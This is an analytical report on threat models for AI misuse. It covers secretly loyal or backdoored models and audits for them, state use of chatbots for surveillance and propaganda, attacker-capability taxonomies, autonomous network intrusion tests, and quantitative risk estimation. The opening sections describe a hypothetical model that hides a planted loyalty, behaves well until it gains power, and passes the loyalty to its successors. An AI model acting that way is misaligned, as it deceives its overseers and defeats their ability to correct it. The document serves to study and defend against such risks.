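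Banerjee thinks a loyal model would need only one of three abilities to gain real power: doing AI research without human help, persuading people with superhuman skill, or controlling robots and other physical systems. Banerjee expects automated research to come first, and Anthropic's figures support this. A loyal model that trained its successors could pass its loyalty on to them indefinitely. Its best strategy would be to behave well until it had real power, so a long record of good behaviour would be weak evidence that a model was safe.

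### Whether defenders have the advantage

Most research on AI with hidden goals concerns accidental misalignment, in which training gives a model goals that nobody chose. Banerjee gives five reasons why secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than accidental misalignment.

Defenders know roughly whom to suspect, because few people have both the motive and the means to corrupt a leading model. A goal that a model acquires by accident, by contrast, could be almost anything. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals, including senior officials in China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, the United States and allied countries, as well as the heads of AI companies. Adding every technical insider would raise the total to between 500 and 2,000.

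Kwon agrees that the list is finite but points out that each name on it takes a lot of work to check. Anyone can test a suspected backdoor trigger by typing it in. To test for loyalty, an auditor has to put the model in many situations where the person's interests are at stake, and then rule out ordinary opinions and random variation. Small demonstrations of secret loyalties already exist. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that auditors working from outside seldom detected them, even when they knew the principal, but that checks of the training data did detect them.

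Defenders can also compare models from different companies. A principal who has corrupted one company's model has probably not corrupted its rivals' models, so a government could give the same task to Claude, Gemini and GPT and look for discrepancies. This may work less well against misalignment, which might affect all the models at once because every company faces the same unsolved problem. The comparison also helps little if one company pulls so far ahead that no other model can check its work. Banerjee thinks this is more likely than not, so the method may fail when the stakes are highest.

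A human attacker who uses an AI to do the technical work still has to tell it what to do, in fairly plain language. Banerjee suggests that companies can therefore concentrate on monitoring what their staff ask AI to do, which is much easier than monitoring everything the AI produces. This wouldn't catch an outsider who poisoned public data, and it might not catch a chief executive, who can demand unmonitored access.

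Banerjee also thinks that catching a culprit once may be enough. The company can fire the employee responsible and retrain the model with some confidence that the problem won't return, whereas accidental misalignment might reappear in the next training run. The risk of being caught deters employees more than governments. Banerjee and Aarne expect an insider to face prosecution, but a state to face only diplomatic consequences and perhaps sanctions. A culprit could also claim that the loyalty was an accident, and the Grok case suggests that this would be hard to disprove.

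The last reason, which Banerjee admits is weak, is that defenders may also learn how to find a loyalty from a method for planting one. They could plant a loyalty in a test model and study the traces this leaves. But an attacker who knows the company's tests can keep adjusting the model until it passes them.

These advantages help against a spy or a rogue engineer if the company's leaders want to catch them. They are much weaker against the leaders themselves, who may control the records, choose the auditors and decide whether to investigate. The argument is therefore least reassuring about the actors who most worry Banerjee, company leaders and states. Banerjee claims only that this defence is easier than defending against misalignment, and is not confident that companies have the necessary monitoring.

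### What states already do with AI

AI companies have caught governments and their contractors using chatbots for surveillance and propaganda, but have not reported an attempted coup. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of users, probably in China, whose requests resembled the work of the country's public security system. They asked ChatGPT to design a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send out risk alerts. ChatGPT gave general advice about storing data but none about collecting it. In an earlier case, Chinese government entities asked for help with a proposal to track the travel of people they had classed as high-risk and connected with the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

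The most detailed account comes from reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit. OpenAI described them in February 2026. The reports covered what the user called "cyber special operations" and claimed that one province alone had 300 people working to silence critics at home and abroad, with similar teams elsewhere. They described operators publishing a fake obituary for a living dissident, filing thousands of complaints to get a critic's social media account restricted, and once posing as US immigration officials to warn a dissident in America. OpenAI matched some of these claims to material online but could not verify them all.

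In October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a report on the campaign, which had gone ahead anyway. The teams also claimed to run open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers. Refusals by one company's model are therefore a minor obstacle to a state. OpenAI and Anthropic see only the operations that use their products, so they may miss the most careful ones.

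Anthropic found a Russian espionage group that needed even less human labour. The group used AI to attack more than 20 organisations, many connected with Ukraine's government and its drone suppliers. When security software detected one of its hacking tools, AI agents rewrote the tool until it went undetected, and people stepped in mainly to refine the process. The group exported private WhatsApp conversations in bulk, targeting at least two former senior Ukrainian officials, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

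Governments also use AI to do the office work of propaganda. Three operations linked to Iranian state institutions used Claude to draft campaign plans, manuals and ministerial documents that would otherwise have required a fully staffed office. Another operation, which Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament. It also wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions not to mention the UAE.

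Most of this propaganda reached hardly anyone. OpenAI found YouTube videos from the campaign against Takaichi with no more than four views each. The two Chinese campaigns in its June report, one about data centres' electricity use and the other about US tariffs, also drew little or no response.

Propaganda spread most widely when the state behind it already had an audience. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write daily material for a radio station founded by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Claude also drafted staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and the operator regularly updated a record of opposition politicians. Claude refused when asked to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them.

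These governments are using AI to replace some of the clerks, writers and programmers that repression requires, which is a modest version of what Davidson and colleagues fear. But the Chinese operation needed hundreds of people, and OpenAI learned about it because one of them pasted internal reports into a foreign chatbot. An operation staffed by AI on the state's own computers would be much less likely to be exposed this way.

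### Hidden political bias

A government or company that controlled a popular chatbot could use it to reach the public without fake accounts. It could build in a political slant, so that conversations about other subjects pushed users toward one side a little at a time.

An open argument can focus on one policy, while a hidden slant can only influence users when they mention that policy. A slant subtle enough to escape notice may be too weak to change many minds, but a chatbot that keeps bringing up politics will make people suspicious.

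A small effect could still matter in a close election. Suppose 40% of voters use a slanted chatbot and 1% of those users switch from one candidate to the other as a result. Then 0.4% of all voters switch, which changes the gap between the candidates by 0.8 percentage points because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. The 1% is invented and may be too high, since people can change their minds about a policy without changing their vote.

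Banerjee calls superhuman persuasion speculative. Hidden bias is more worrying in a system that acts than in one that only talks, because a model that ranks job applicants, reviews software or trains its own successor can help whoever it secretly serves without changing anyone's mind. An auditor who checked only the model's answers to political questions would miss this.

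## Describing an actor precisely

Before an AI company can test whether a model would help a terrorist, it has to decide who will play the terrorist, including how much biology that person knows, how much time and money they have, and whether they work alone. The word "terrorist" is too broad to guide these choices, because it applies to a man with a knife and a chatbot as well as to a cult with its own chemists and a sarin factory.

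Labels like this describe an actor's aim, but people tend to infer ability from them too. A single extortionist stole from many organisations at once and one Chinese propaganda campaign reached almost nobody, yet people tend to picture scammers as crude and states as brilliant. An actor's abilities can also change while its aim stays the same. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the annual review by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient but probably won't fundamentally change their goals.

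The labels also overlap. North Korean government hackers steal cryptocurrency to fund the state, so they want both money and power. An engineer at an AI company who takes payments from a foreign intelligence service is an insider, a criminal and part of a state operation. Analysts could easily file that engineer under different headings, and some might count the engineer twice.

### People the three aims leave out

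A stalker usually wants control over one particular person. Stalkers often already know the victim's habits and friends, so they might ask an AI system to find a new address or imitate somebody the victim trusts. Either request on its own could come from an old friend or a worried relative. The harm falls on a single person, which is probably why stalkers rarely appear in threat models about catastrophes, but stalkers far outnumber would-be mass killers.

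People who make sexual abuse images have a much shorter path to harm, because making the image is itself harmful. They can do it at home with an open-weight image model. A developer mainly needs to know whether the model will produce such images at all, so uplift is not a very useful measure here. When the images show children, testing this by trying to generate them is a crime in many countries.

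Hobbyists break safeguards out of curiosity or to impress each other, and many of them mean no harm. They matter because they publish what they find. The backdoor that "Pliny the Liberator" opened in DeepSeek's model, for example, was available to people who could not have made it themselves.

Anthropic lists several other kinds of actor in its September 2026 report, including commercial spyware vendors and politically motivated individuals. It also accuses rival AI companies of "distillation", or training a model on another model's answers. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts for this and exchanged nearly 3 million messages a day with Claude at their peak. These operators presumably wanted to make money, as romance scammers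 do, but the two groups have almost nothing else in common.

### RAND's five tiers

One way to be more exact is to rank actors by what they can do. RAND, an American research organisation, drew up a scale of this kind for a 2024 report on protecting AI models from theft. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, summarises its five tiers:

1. amateurs
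2. professional hackers who take opportunities as they arise
3. cybercrime syndicates and insiders
4. the standard operations of the institutions most capable of cyberattacks
5. the top-priority operations of the very best of those institutions

RAND describes each tier by its staff, knowledge, equipment, money and time. For example, the second tier is one person proficient in information security, with a few weeks, a budget of up to $10,000 and their own computer equipment.

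This works well for a security team deciding how strong its defences should be, because a defence that stops one tier should usually stop the tiers below it. It works less well for misuse in general, because it relies on staff, knowledge and money rising together. An insider may have no staff or money, but RAND puts insiders alongside crime syndicates because of their access.

Which actor is most dangerous also depends on the threat. Google DeepMind argues in its safety policy that the people who would gain most from AI help with chemical or biological weapons have low to medium resources, and are therefore unlikely to be as capable of stealing a model as RAND's third tier. Ranking actors by their ability to steal a model would put these people near the bottom, even if they most needed its help.

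### Six attributes and two terrorists

Zhang (not the Zhang who led the biology trial) wrote the paper as a master's student at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It replaces the single scale with six, each describing one thing an actor has or lacks rather than who the actor is. The table applies the six scales to Zhang's example of a biologist and to an invented armed group. A newspaper would call both terrorists.

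| Attribute, from lowest to highest | Radicalised biologist | Armed group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication: from typing requests into a chatbot to inventing new AI methods | Uses ordinary chatbots | Runs and retrains open-weight models |
| Prior domain knowledge: from none to mastery | Graduate training in microbiology | None in biology |
| Organisational capacity: from one person or a small cluster to an institution of 100 or more | Works alone | 60 members under a central command |
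| Operational infrastructure: from public resources to large, purpose-built facilities | Shared university laboratory | Its own workshop and computers |
| Financial capacity: from under $1,000 to over $10 million | Under $1,000 | $2 million |
| Time horizon: from under a day to six months or more | One to six months | Several years |

The biologist already knows the subject, so a quiz on virology would be a poor measure of how much a model could help. Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps experienced biologists plan. To match the rest of the profile, each participant would work alone over several weeks, use an ordinary chatbot with its safeguards on, and spend no more than $1,000.

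A test for the armed group should use participants who know no biology and who work as a team over many sessions, dividing up the tasks. They should have a large budget and a model without safeguards, since the group retrains its own. The main question is whether AI could replace the specialist the group lacks. The biology trials with novices are closer to this test than to the one for the biologist.

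A model might pass one of these tests and fail the other. If it explained textbook biology well but planned badly, it would help the armed group more than the biologist. If a company reported only that its model gave "terrorists" little help, readers would have to guess which of the two it meant.

The number of attempts a test allows should also depend on the actor, because repeated attempts make success more likely, just as they help an actor get past refusals. If a model completes a harmful task once in 50 tries, it has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and about an 87% chance in 100. A test that stops at five would therefore greatly understate the risk from a patient, well-funded group.

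Zhang bases the money and time scales partly on past attacks. In a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. The 11 September attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 prices, and Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme about $69 million. The figures on time are less satisfactory. For physical attacks, Zhang uses a set of American terrorism cases, in which about one in five plotters took ten days or less to prepare. For cyberattacks, Zhang uses the time intruders spent in a network before they were detected, which had a median of 14 days in 2025. Zhang acknowledges that this leaves out all the preparation.

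Five of the attributes have five tiers and infrastructure has four, which gives 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500 possible profiles. A company could not test them all and would have to choose a few, but outsiders could then see which ones it had chosen and object.

The scheme has some gaps. It covers only cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a stalker's knowledge of the victim doesn't count as domain knowledge. It also leaves out willingness to take risks and legal authority, which makes a president or chief executive dangerous. The attributes can also change one another, since money buys equipment and the armed group might recruit the biologist.

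Different evaluators might also score the same actor differently. Zhang's description of the biologist mentions only basic consumer chatbots, but the accompanying code puts the biologist in the second tier of technical sophistication, which is for people who run their own models. The tier determines whether a test should include a company's filters.

### How AI companies describe attackers

Companies' descriptions are mostly much vaguer than this. Zhang collected every description of an attacker, for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, in the safety policies of twelve AI developers as of 21 April 2026.

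The most detailed description came from Magic, a company that makes AI for programming. One of its thresholds concerns an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Magic doesn't mention accomplices or equipment, but a tester could still build an experiment from this description. Magic's policy, from July 2024, was also the oldest in the survey.

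Other companies defined some of their terms. Amazon's "moderately skilled" hacker has an undergraduate-level understanding of cyberattacks, and Microsoft's expert in weapons of mass destruction has a doctorate in a related field. But Microsoft also referred to a "low-skilled actor" in cyberattacks without defining that skill level. Meta wrote of "a group with extensive resources", which could describe a rich cult or a national weapons programme. OpenAI defined a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, but it didn't define "terrorists" or "professional hackers".

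Anthropic described attackers in some detail for chemical and biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker in either field. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two major developers of open-weight models, had published almost nothing of the kind. Zhang finds this especially worrying because these companies have to think about attackers before release.

Several of the same companies say they want realistic tests. Meta aims to model competent, motivated adversaries, and OpenAI tries to approximate the most a real attacker could get out of a model. Outsiders can't check either claim without knowing which attacker the company means.

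Zhang proposes that companies publish full profiles in their safety policies and explain, with each new model, how their tests match the profiles. An independent body would check this and keep a public register. Medical researchers similarly register a trial's design in advance, so that they can't change what they were looking for after seeing the results.

Companies revise these policies often, and Anthropic and Meta had both done so in the same month as the survey, so some of the wording may have changed since. OpenAI later assessed its Astra model against a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity that describes no attacker. A model reaches it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. This omission is easier to defend than the others, because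 the user's skill matters little if the model needs only a goal.

### Whether skill still separates attackers

The best evidence on this comes from cyberattacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the actor's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for the actual or potential damage.

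They then took skill out of the score and checked how well it predicted the rest. The correlation was only 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring it gives about 0.08, so skill accounted for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques an actor used was no better a predictor, with a correlation of 0.27.

The highest-scoring actor, a suspected state-sponsored group, used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk actors. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another. People chose the overall direction and controlled the final theft of data, while Claude decided what to probe next.

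Most of the accounts used AI for preparation. About 67% used it to write malicious software, while only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move through a network after breaking in. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, partly because the scoring system gives extra weight to such activities.

The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work without having to become more skilled, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise.

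The weak correlation doesn't prove that skill has stopped mattering. Claude graded each actor's skill from their requests and use of tools, which may be a poor measure of what they could do alone. The sample included only people Anthropic had caught and whose activities it could describe in detail. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), points out that more sophisticated attackers may deliberately use other companies' models or open ones. If the most skilled attackers are missing, the study can't measure how much more dangerous they are than everyone else.

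By September 2026 Anthropic went further and said that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind an operation. Its report described Russian spies, lone criminals and a single political activist who attacked European parties using stolen access to AI services. Each ran a campaign against several victims that, in Anthropic's view, would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Another operation, run partly by undergraduates at a Chinese university, used Claude to search for software flaws around the clock. CyberScoop reported that one of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

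Anthropic says these cases aren't typical. The cases also suggest that some kinds of skill are harder for AI to replace. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, who ran a large operation to collect stolen passwords and access keys, left their own server's address and several of their own access keys exposed. AI could do much of this person's hacking, but it didn't prevent careless mistakes like these, which help investigators.

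### A hardened network for $168

A controlled test can measure more directly how much skill AI replaces. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports such a test by the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that evaluates advanced models. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest the institute has built. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, it had no weak route deliberately included for the model to find.

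Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts, without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost of a success was about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed and tested their own hypotheses about the network and built tools for the purpose, which the institute hadn't seen a model do in its earlier simulations.

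On Zhang's scales, an attack like the quickest run needs only the lowest tier of money, time and organisation, and the user has to supply very little besides a goal.

The test conditions made the attack easier in several ways. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer couldn't expect the same help. The network had automatic defences but no security team watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, so although they had no passwords, they effectively started from a position that a real attacker would first have to reach. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left the models less to search but also fewer ways in.

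The result is strong evidence that AI can replace a skilled hacker once someone has a foothold in an unmonitored network. It is much weaker evidence that AI can replace one in gaining that foothold or staying hidden afterwards. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that future tests should include active defenders. The institute plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start with a foothold.

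AI models may also still be unable to do the hardest work. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which includes tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of those rated "Elite". An attacker who needs that level of skill may have to find a person who has it.

Access to a capable model without safeguards may now distinguish attackers better than ordinary hacking skill does. Vetted security professionals have some of this access, and others may steal it. Everyone else can wait for open-weight models to catch up. The Decoder reported that these were about seven months behind the leading closed models on an earlier simulated network, and much cheaper to run. A long test run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model wasn't necessarily as capable. The AI Security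 Institute warned that the seven-month gap doesn't predict how soon open models will match the latest jumps in ability.

Real attackers don't yet seem to need the latest models. In November 2026 the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers combined widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but exploited familiar weaknesses with tools a typical attacker could already get. The agency thought good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

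This is compatible with the result on Zero Energy. The institute tested the best models against a well-built network, while the NCSC sees what attackers actually do. Few of them will do original research while so many organisations leave old flaws unrepaired, and AI has made it easier to attack those organisations without much skill. A well-run company is still safe from most of these attackers, but how long that lasts may depend on how soon they get a model like Astra without its safeguards.

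## Turning a threat model into an estimate

A company can describe an attacker precisely and still not know how much to spend on stopping them. It also needs a rough estimate of how often the attack would succeed and how much damage it would do, with and without the company's AI model. Nuclear engineers have made estimates of this kind for decades. AI companies mostly test whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, and add safeguards if it has. This approach doesn't estimate how much risk the ability creates or how much of that risk the safeguards remove.

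### From stages to a number

An estimate starts with a scenario, which combines an actor, a target and a method. There are far more combinations than anyone could study, so analysts pick plausible ones and break each into the stages an attacker has to complete. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends that they first estimate every part of the scenario without AI. They then choose a measure of AI ability, such as a test score, and ask experts how each part would change for an attacker whose AI scores that well. Finally, they combine the answers. The basic formula is

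expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × loss per success.

The probability of success is the product of the stage probabilities, because failure at any stage ends the attempt.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 groups want to carry out the same kind of attack and each has a 2% chance of trying in a given year. A group that tries makes one attempt, so they make an average of 50 × 0.02 = 1 attempt a year. The attack has three stages and causes $1 billion in damage if it succeeds.

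| Invented example | Without AI | With AI | With AI and twice as many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Stage 1: working out a plan | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Stage 2: making the preparations | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Stage 3: carrying it out undetected | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Successes per year | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| Average time between successes | 167 years | 56 years | 28 years |
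| Expected loss per year | $6 million | $18 million | $36 million |

AI doubles the first stage's chance of success and multiplies the second stage's by 1.5, so overall success becomes three times as likely. The risk rises from $6 million to $18 million a year, so the marginal risk is $12 million a year.

The third stage limits how much AI can raise the chance of success. Even if AI made the first two stages certain, nine attempts in ten would still fail at the third. If the police or a supplier's checks cut the third stage's probability from 0.1 to 0.033, that would cancel AI's whole effect without any change to the AI.

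AI could also increase the number of attempts, which has no such ceiling. It might persuade more groups that the attack is feasible, or save a group enough time to try again. Doubling the number of attempts would double the expected loss if the newcomers were as competent as the groups that would have tried anyway, but they may be less competent.

Each stage probability is conditional on the earlier stages. The 0.2 means that one in five of the groups that completed the first stage would complete the second, and those groups are probably abler than average. AI can therefore lower this number while helping the attackers. Suppose AI doubles the share of groups that complete the first stage, from 0.3 to 0.6, but doesn't help with the second, where the extra groups have only a 5% chance. The second-stage probability then drops from 0.2 to 0.125, the average of 0.2 and 0.05. The chance of completing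 both stages rises from 0.06 to 0.075, whereas leaving the second-stage probability at 0.2 would give 0.12. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem by estimating the stages separately for each level of skill.

Treating every stage as a single obstacle can understate the risk. If an attacker can get past the third stage by either of two independent routes, each with a 0.1 chance of success, the probability of getting past it is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19. An analyst who thought of only one route would understate the risk by almost half.

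Uncertainty grows quickly when people multiply guesses. If each of the three original probabilities could be half or double the stated value, the number of successes a year could range from 0.00075 to 0.048, a 64-fold difference. The extremes are unlikely, since all three guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction. Analysts often estimate how unlikely they are with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value from each number's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of results.

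### Nine cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) was one of the first systematic attempts to turn threat models of AI misuse into estimates. A team led by SaferAI, a research organisation, modelled nine scenarios, from an amateur who sends fake invoices to a leading state that steals missile designs.

The team favoured attacks that had been common in the past, and dropped unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates and scenarios in which it expected AI to make no real difference. That is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but it means the results can't show what share of all cyberattacks AI makes worse.

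In the scenario that Murray and colleagues describe most fully, groups of about ten criminals break into small and medium-sized companies, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. To estimate the number of such groups without AI, the team started with roughly 700 partners of ransomware services. Narrowing these by group size, type of victim, type of extortion and method of entry left about ten groups, with a plausible range of one to 40. Each group made about 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500. The total could therefore be anywhere from 75 to 20,000 attempts a year, before accounting for how many succeed.

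Part of the difficulty was deciding what counts as an attempt. One source reported 493 million ransomware attempts in one year, which would mean each criminal made about 160,000. The source probably counted every phishing email or automated scan. Murray and colleagues counted only attempts to exploit a flaw the criminal had already found.

Multiplying the team's most likely values for the nine stages from break-in to encryption gives a success rate of about 6%. That would mean

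10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 ≈ 130 successful attacks a year.

Murray and colleagues ran simulations instead of doing a single calculation like this one, because multiplying the most likely values doesn't give the average when the ranges are lopsided. For example, a range from one to 40 that peaks at ten has an average above ten.

To estimate the effect of AI, the team used two sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of hacking exercises, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Nine security experts, out of 43 invited, estimated what would happen in each part of the ransomware scenario if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. Then they discussed their reasons and estimated again.

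This required 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each round, so the team didn't repeat it for the other eight scenarios. Instead, it had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. Each run of the simulation took all its numbers from the same expert, so that a consistently pessimistic expert stayed pessimistic throughout the run.

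### What the cyber models found

The AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most in amateur phishing. It fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI, which lowered the average even when nothing else had changed.

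In some scenarios the increase came mainly from AI bringing in more attackers, and in others from AI making attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause. The results did not consistently show AI helping unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse.

Humans also assessed the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared with those of the simulated experts. The two groups gave similar probabilities, differing by 6% on average. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the humans expected a much larger increase in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. If humans would have differed as much from the simulated experts on the other scenarios, most of the published increases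 are too small. The human estimates had flaws too. One person's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they had overlooked that figure, and another gave the same answer however capable the AI was.

Other simplifications push the estimates in different directions. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers could use the AI without any safeguards and that defenders wouldn't improve, which makes the risk look larger. But experts find it hard to allow for rare disasters when they estimate average damage, which probably makes it look smaller. None of the tests involved deceiving people, which phishing depends on. The method also fails for entirely new kinds of attack, which have no earlier rate to multiply. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They published them so that critics could identify which ones they disagreed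 with, and this may be the exercise's main use.

The results are also dated. In October 2025 the best models solved about 55% of the Cybench tasks. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench as a measure because models solved about 93%. Murray and colleagues had treated AI that could do every task as a hypothetical future, but models could now do nearly every task in one of their two tests.

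### A figure of $68 billion

Using the same formula, Anterola and colleagues estimated that global cybercrime losses would rise by $67.9 billion a year if anyone could buy access to a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

The estimate starts from an outside figure for the cost of cybercrime without AI, about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. All the dollar results are proportional to this baseline. Using the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 instead would have made them about thirty times smaller. Reported losses certainly understate the world's total, but the comparison shows how much the results depend on a baseline chosen before AI enters the calculation.

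The rest of the model is mostly the researchers' own assumptions, as they say plainly. They set the number of attacks, success rates and losses for ten kinds of attack so that the total came to $500 billion. Their finding that low-skilled crime accounts for 73% of the added harm follows from how they divided up that total. They also assumed that AI would not help defenders. If defenders used AI to cancel all the added low-skilled crime, $18.25 billion of the added harm would remain.

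Anterola and colleagues are most confident that public access would add more than $1 billion a year in damage, a benchmark they took from a Californian law. This conclusion holds across their whole range for the cost of cybercrime, but varying that cost doesn't test their assumptions about how much AI helps attackers, which matter just as much. The law also refers to damage from a single incident, while their estimate adds up many small crimes over a year.

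The model may be more useful for setting targets. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a company would have to cut attackers' effective use of its AI system to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access (1 ÷ 67.9). A company that sells access only to vetted customers can then ask whether its identity checks and monitoring are good enough to do that, although nobody has published the data needed to answer this.

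For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues decided the evidence was too thin to support any figure. Existing tests mostly measure whether AI helps people find and understand information, and researchers have no agreed way to measure how much it helps with some of the most important practical stages.

### Where the numbers come from

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts the evidence on malicious use into plausibility, performance and observed use. Each kind can help estimate a different part of the formula.

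Plausibility means that an AI system can do the harmful task even once. Before a release, testers act as attackers and try to get the system to do it. One success establishes plausibility, but a failure doesn't rule it out, because someone else may write a better prompt or give the system better tools. Goldstein and Sastry mention research in which a model did better when the request began with "Take a deep breath". They suggest leaving a safety margin by treating a system that comes close as if it had succeeded. This evidence shows that AI might raise a stage probability, but not by how much.

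Performance evidence shows how well, how reliably and how cheaply the system does the task compared with the alternatives. The stage probabilities with and without AI should come from this evidence, most directly from uplift trials. Treating evidence of plausibility as evidence of performance can cause needless alarm. In a 2023 exercise, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got chatbots to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic. The result attracted policymakers' attention, but nobody had checked whether the students could have done as well with a search engine.

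Experiments on real targets are more informative but much rarer, since most would be unethical. Goldstein and Sastry cite one in which researchers sent letters, some written by people and some by AI, to 7,132 US state legislators. The legislators answered the AI's letters only slightly less often. The result is good evidence that someone could fake public opinion this way, but it doesn't show that anyone was doing it.

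Investigators study observed use of AI to try to find out who is using it for harmful purposes, what exactly they use it for, and how often. Their findings can provide the number of actors and attempts for an estimate, which laboratory tests cannot measure. They can also correct mistaken expectations. In the 1980s, US government analysts worried that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide from the police.

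Romance scams are unusual because we have all three kinds of evidence for them. Chatbots can keep up the deception, volunteers complied with an AI partner more often than with a human one, and insiders described using chatbots every day. For an engineered epidemic, there is evidence about plausibility and some about performance, but the number of attempts in the formula is still almost a pure guess.

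### Counting incidents

News reports are the easiest source of observed cases. Schneier (2024), in *Taxonomy of Generative AI Misuse*, highlighted an early study of about 200 cases of misuse reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Two of the researchers independently read each media report and noted the tactics it described. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since it predates AI agents that can work through a network for hours. A collection like this can show that people use a tactic, but not how common it is, because journalists don't write about ordinary cases.

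The largest public collection is the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers add to. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives its size as 5,499 reports of 1,366 separate incidents as of March 2026, about four per incident. Counting reports would therefore give the most famous cases too much weight. The database also includes accidents, such as a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian. Contributors can record whether an attacker intended harm, but most don't, so a researcher who wants to count deliberate misuse has to read and sort the cases again.

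In *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, Huwyler (2025) sorted 133 incidents from 30 May to 17 November 2025 into nine categories. Misuse accounted for 81 incidents (61%), unreliable answers from AI systems for 36, and problems with outside suppliers for seven. The other six categories, which include data poisoning and privacy breaches, accounted for only nine incidents in total.

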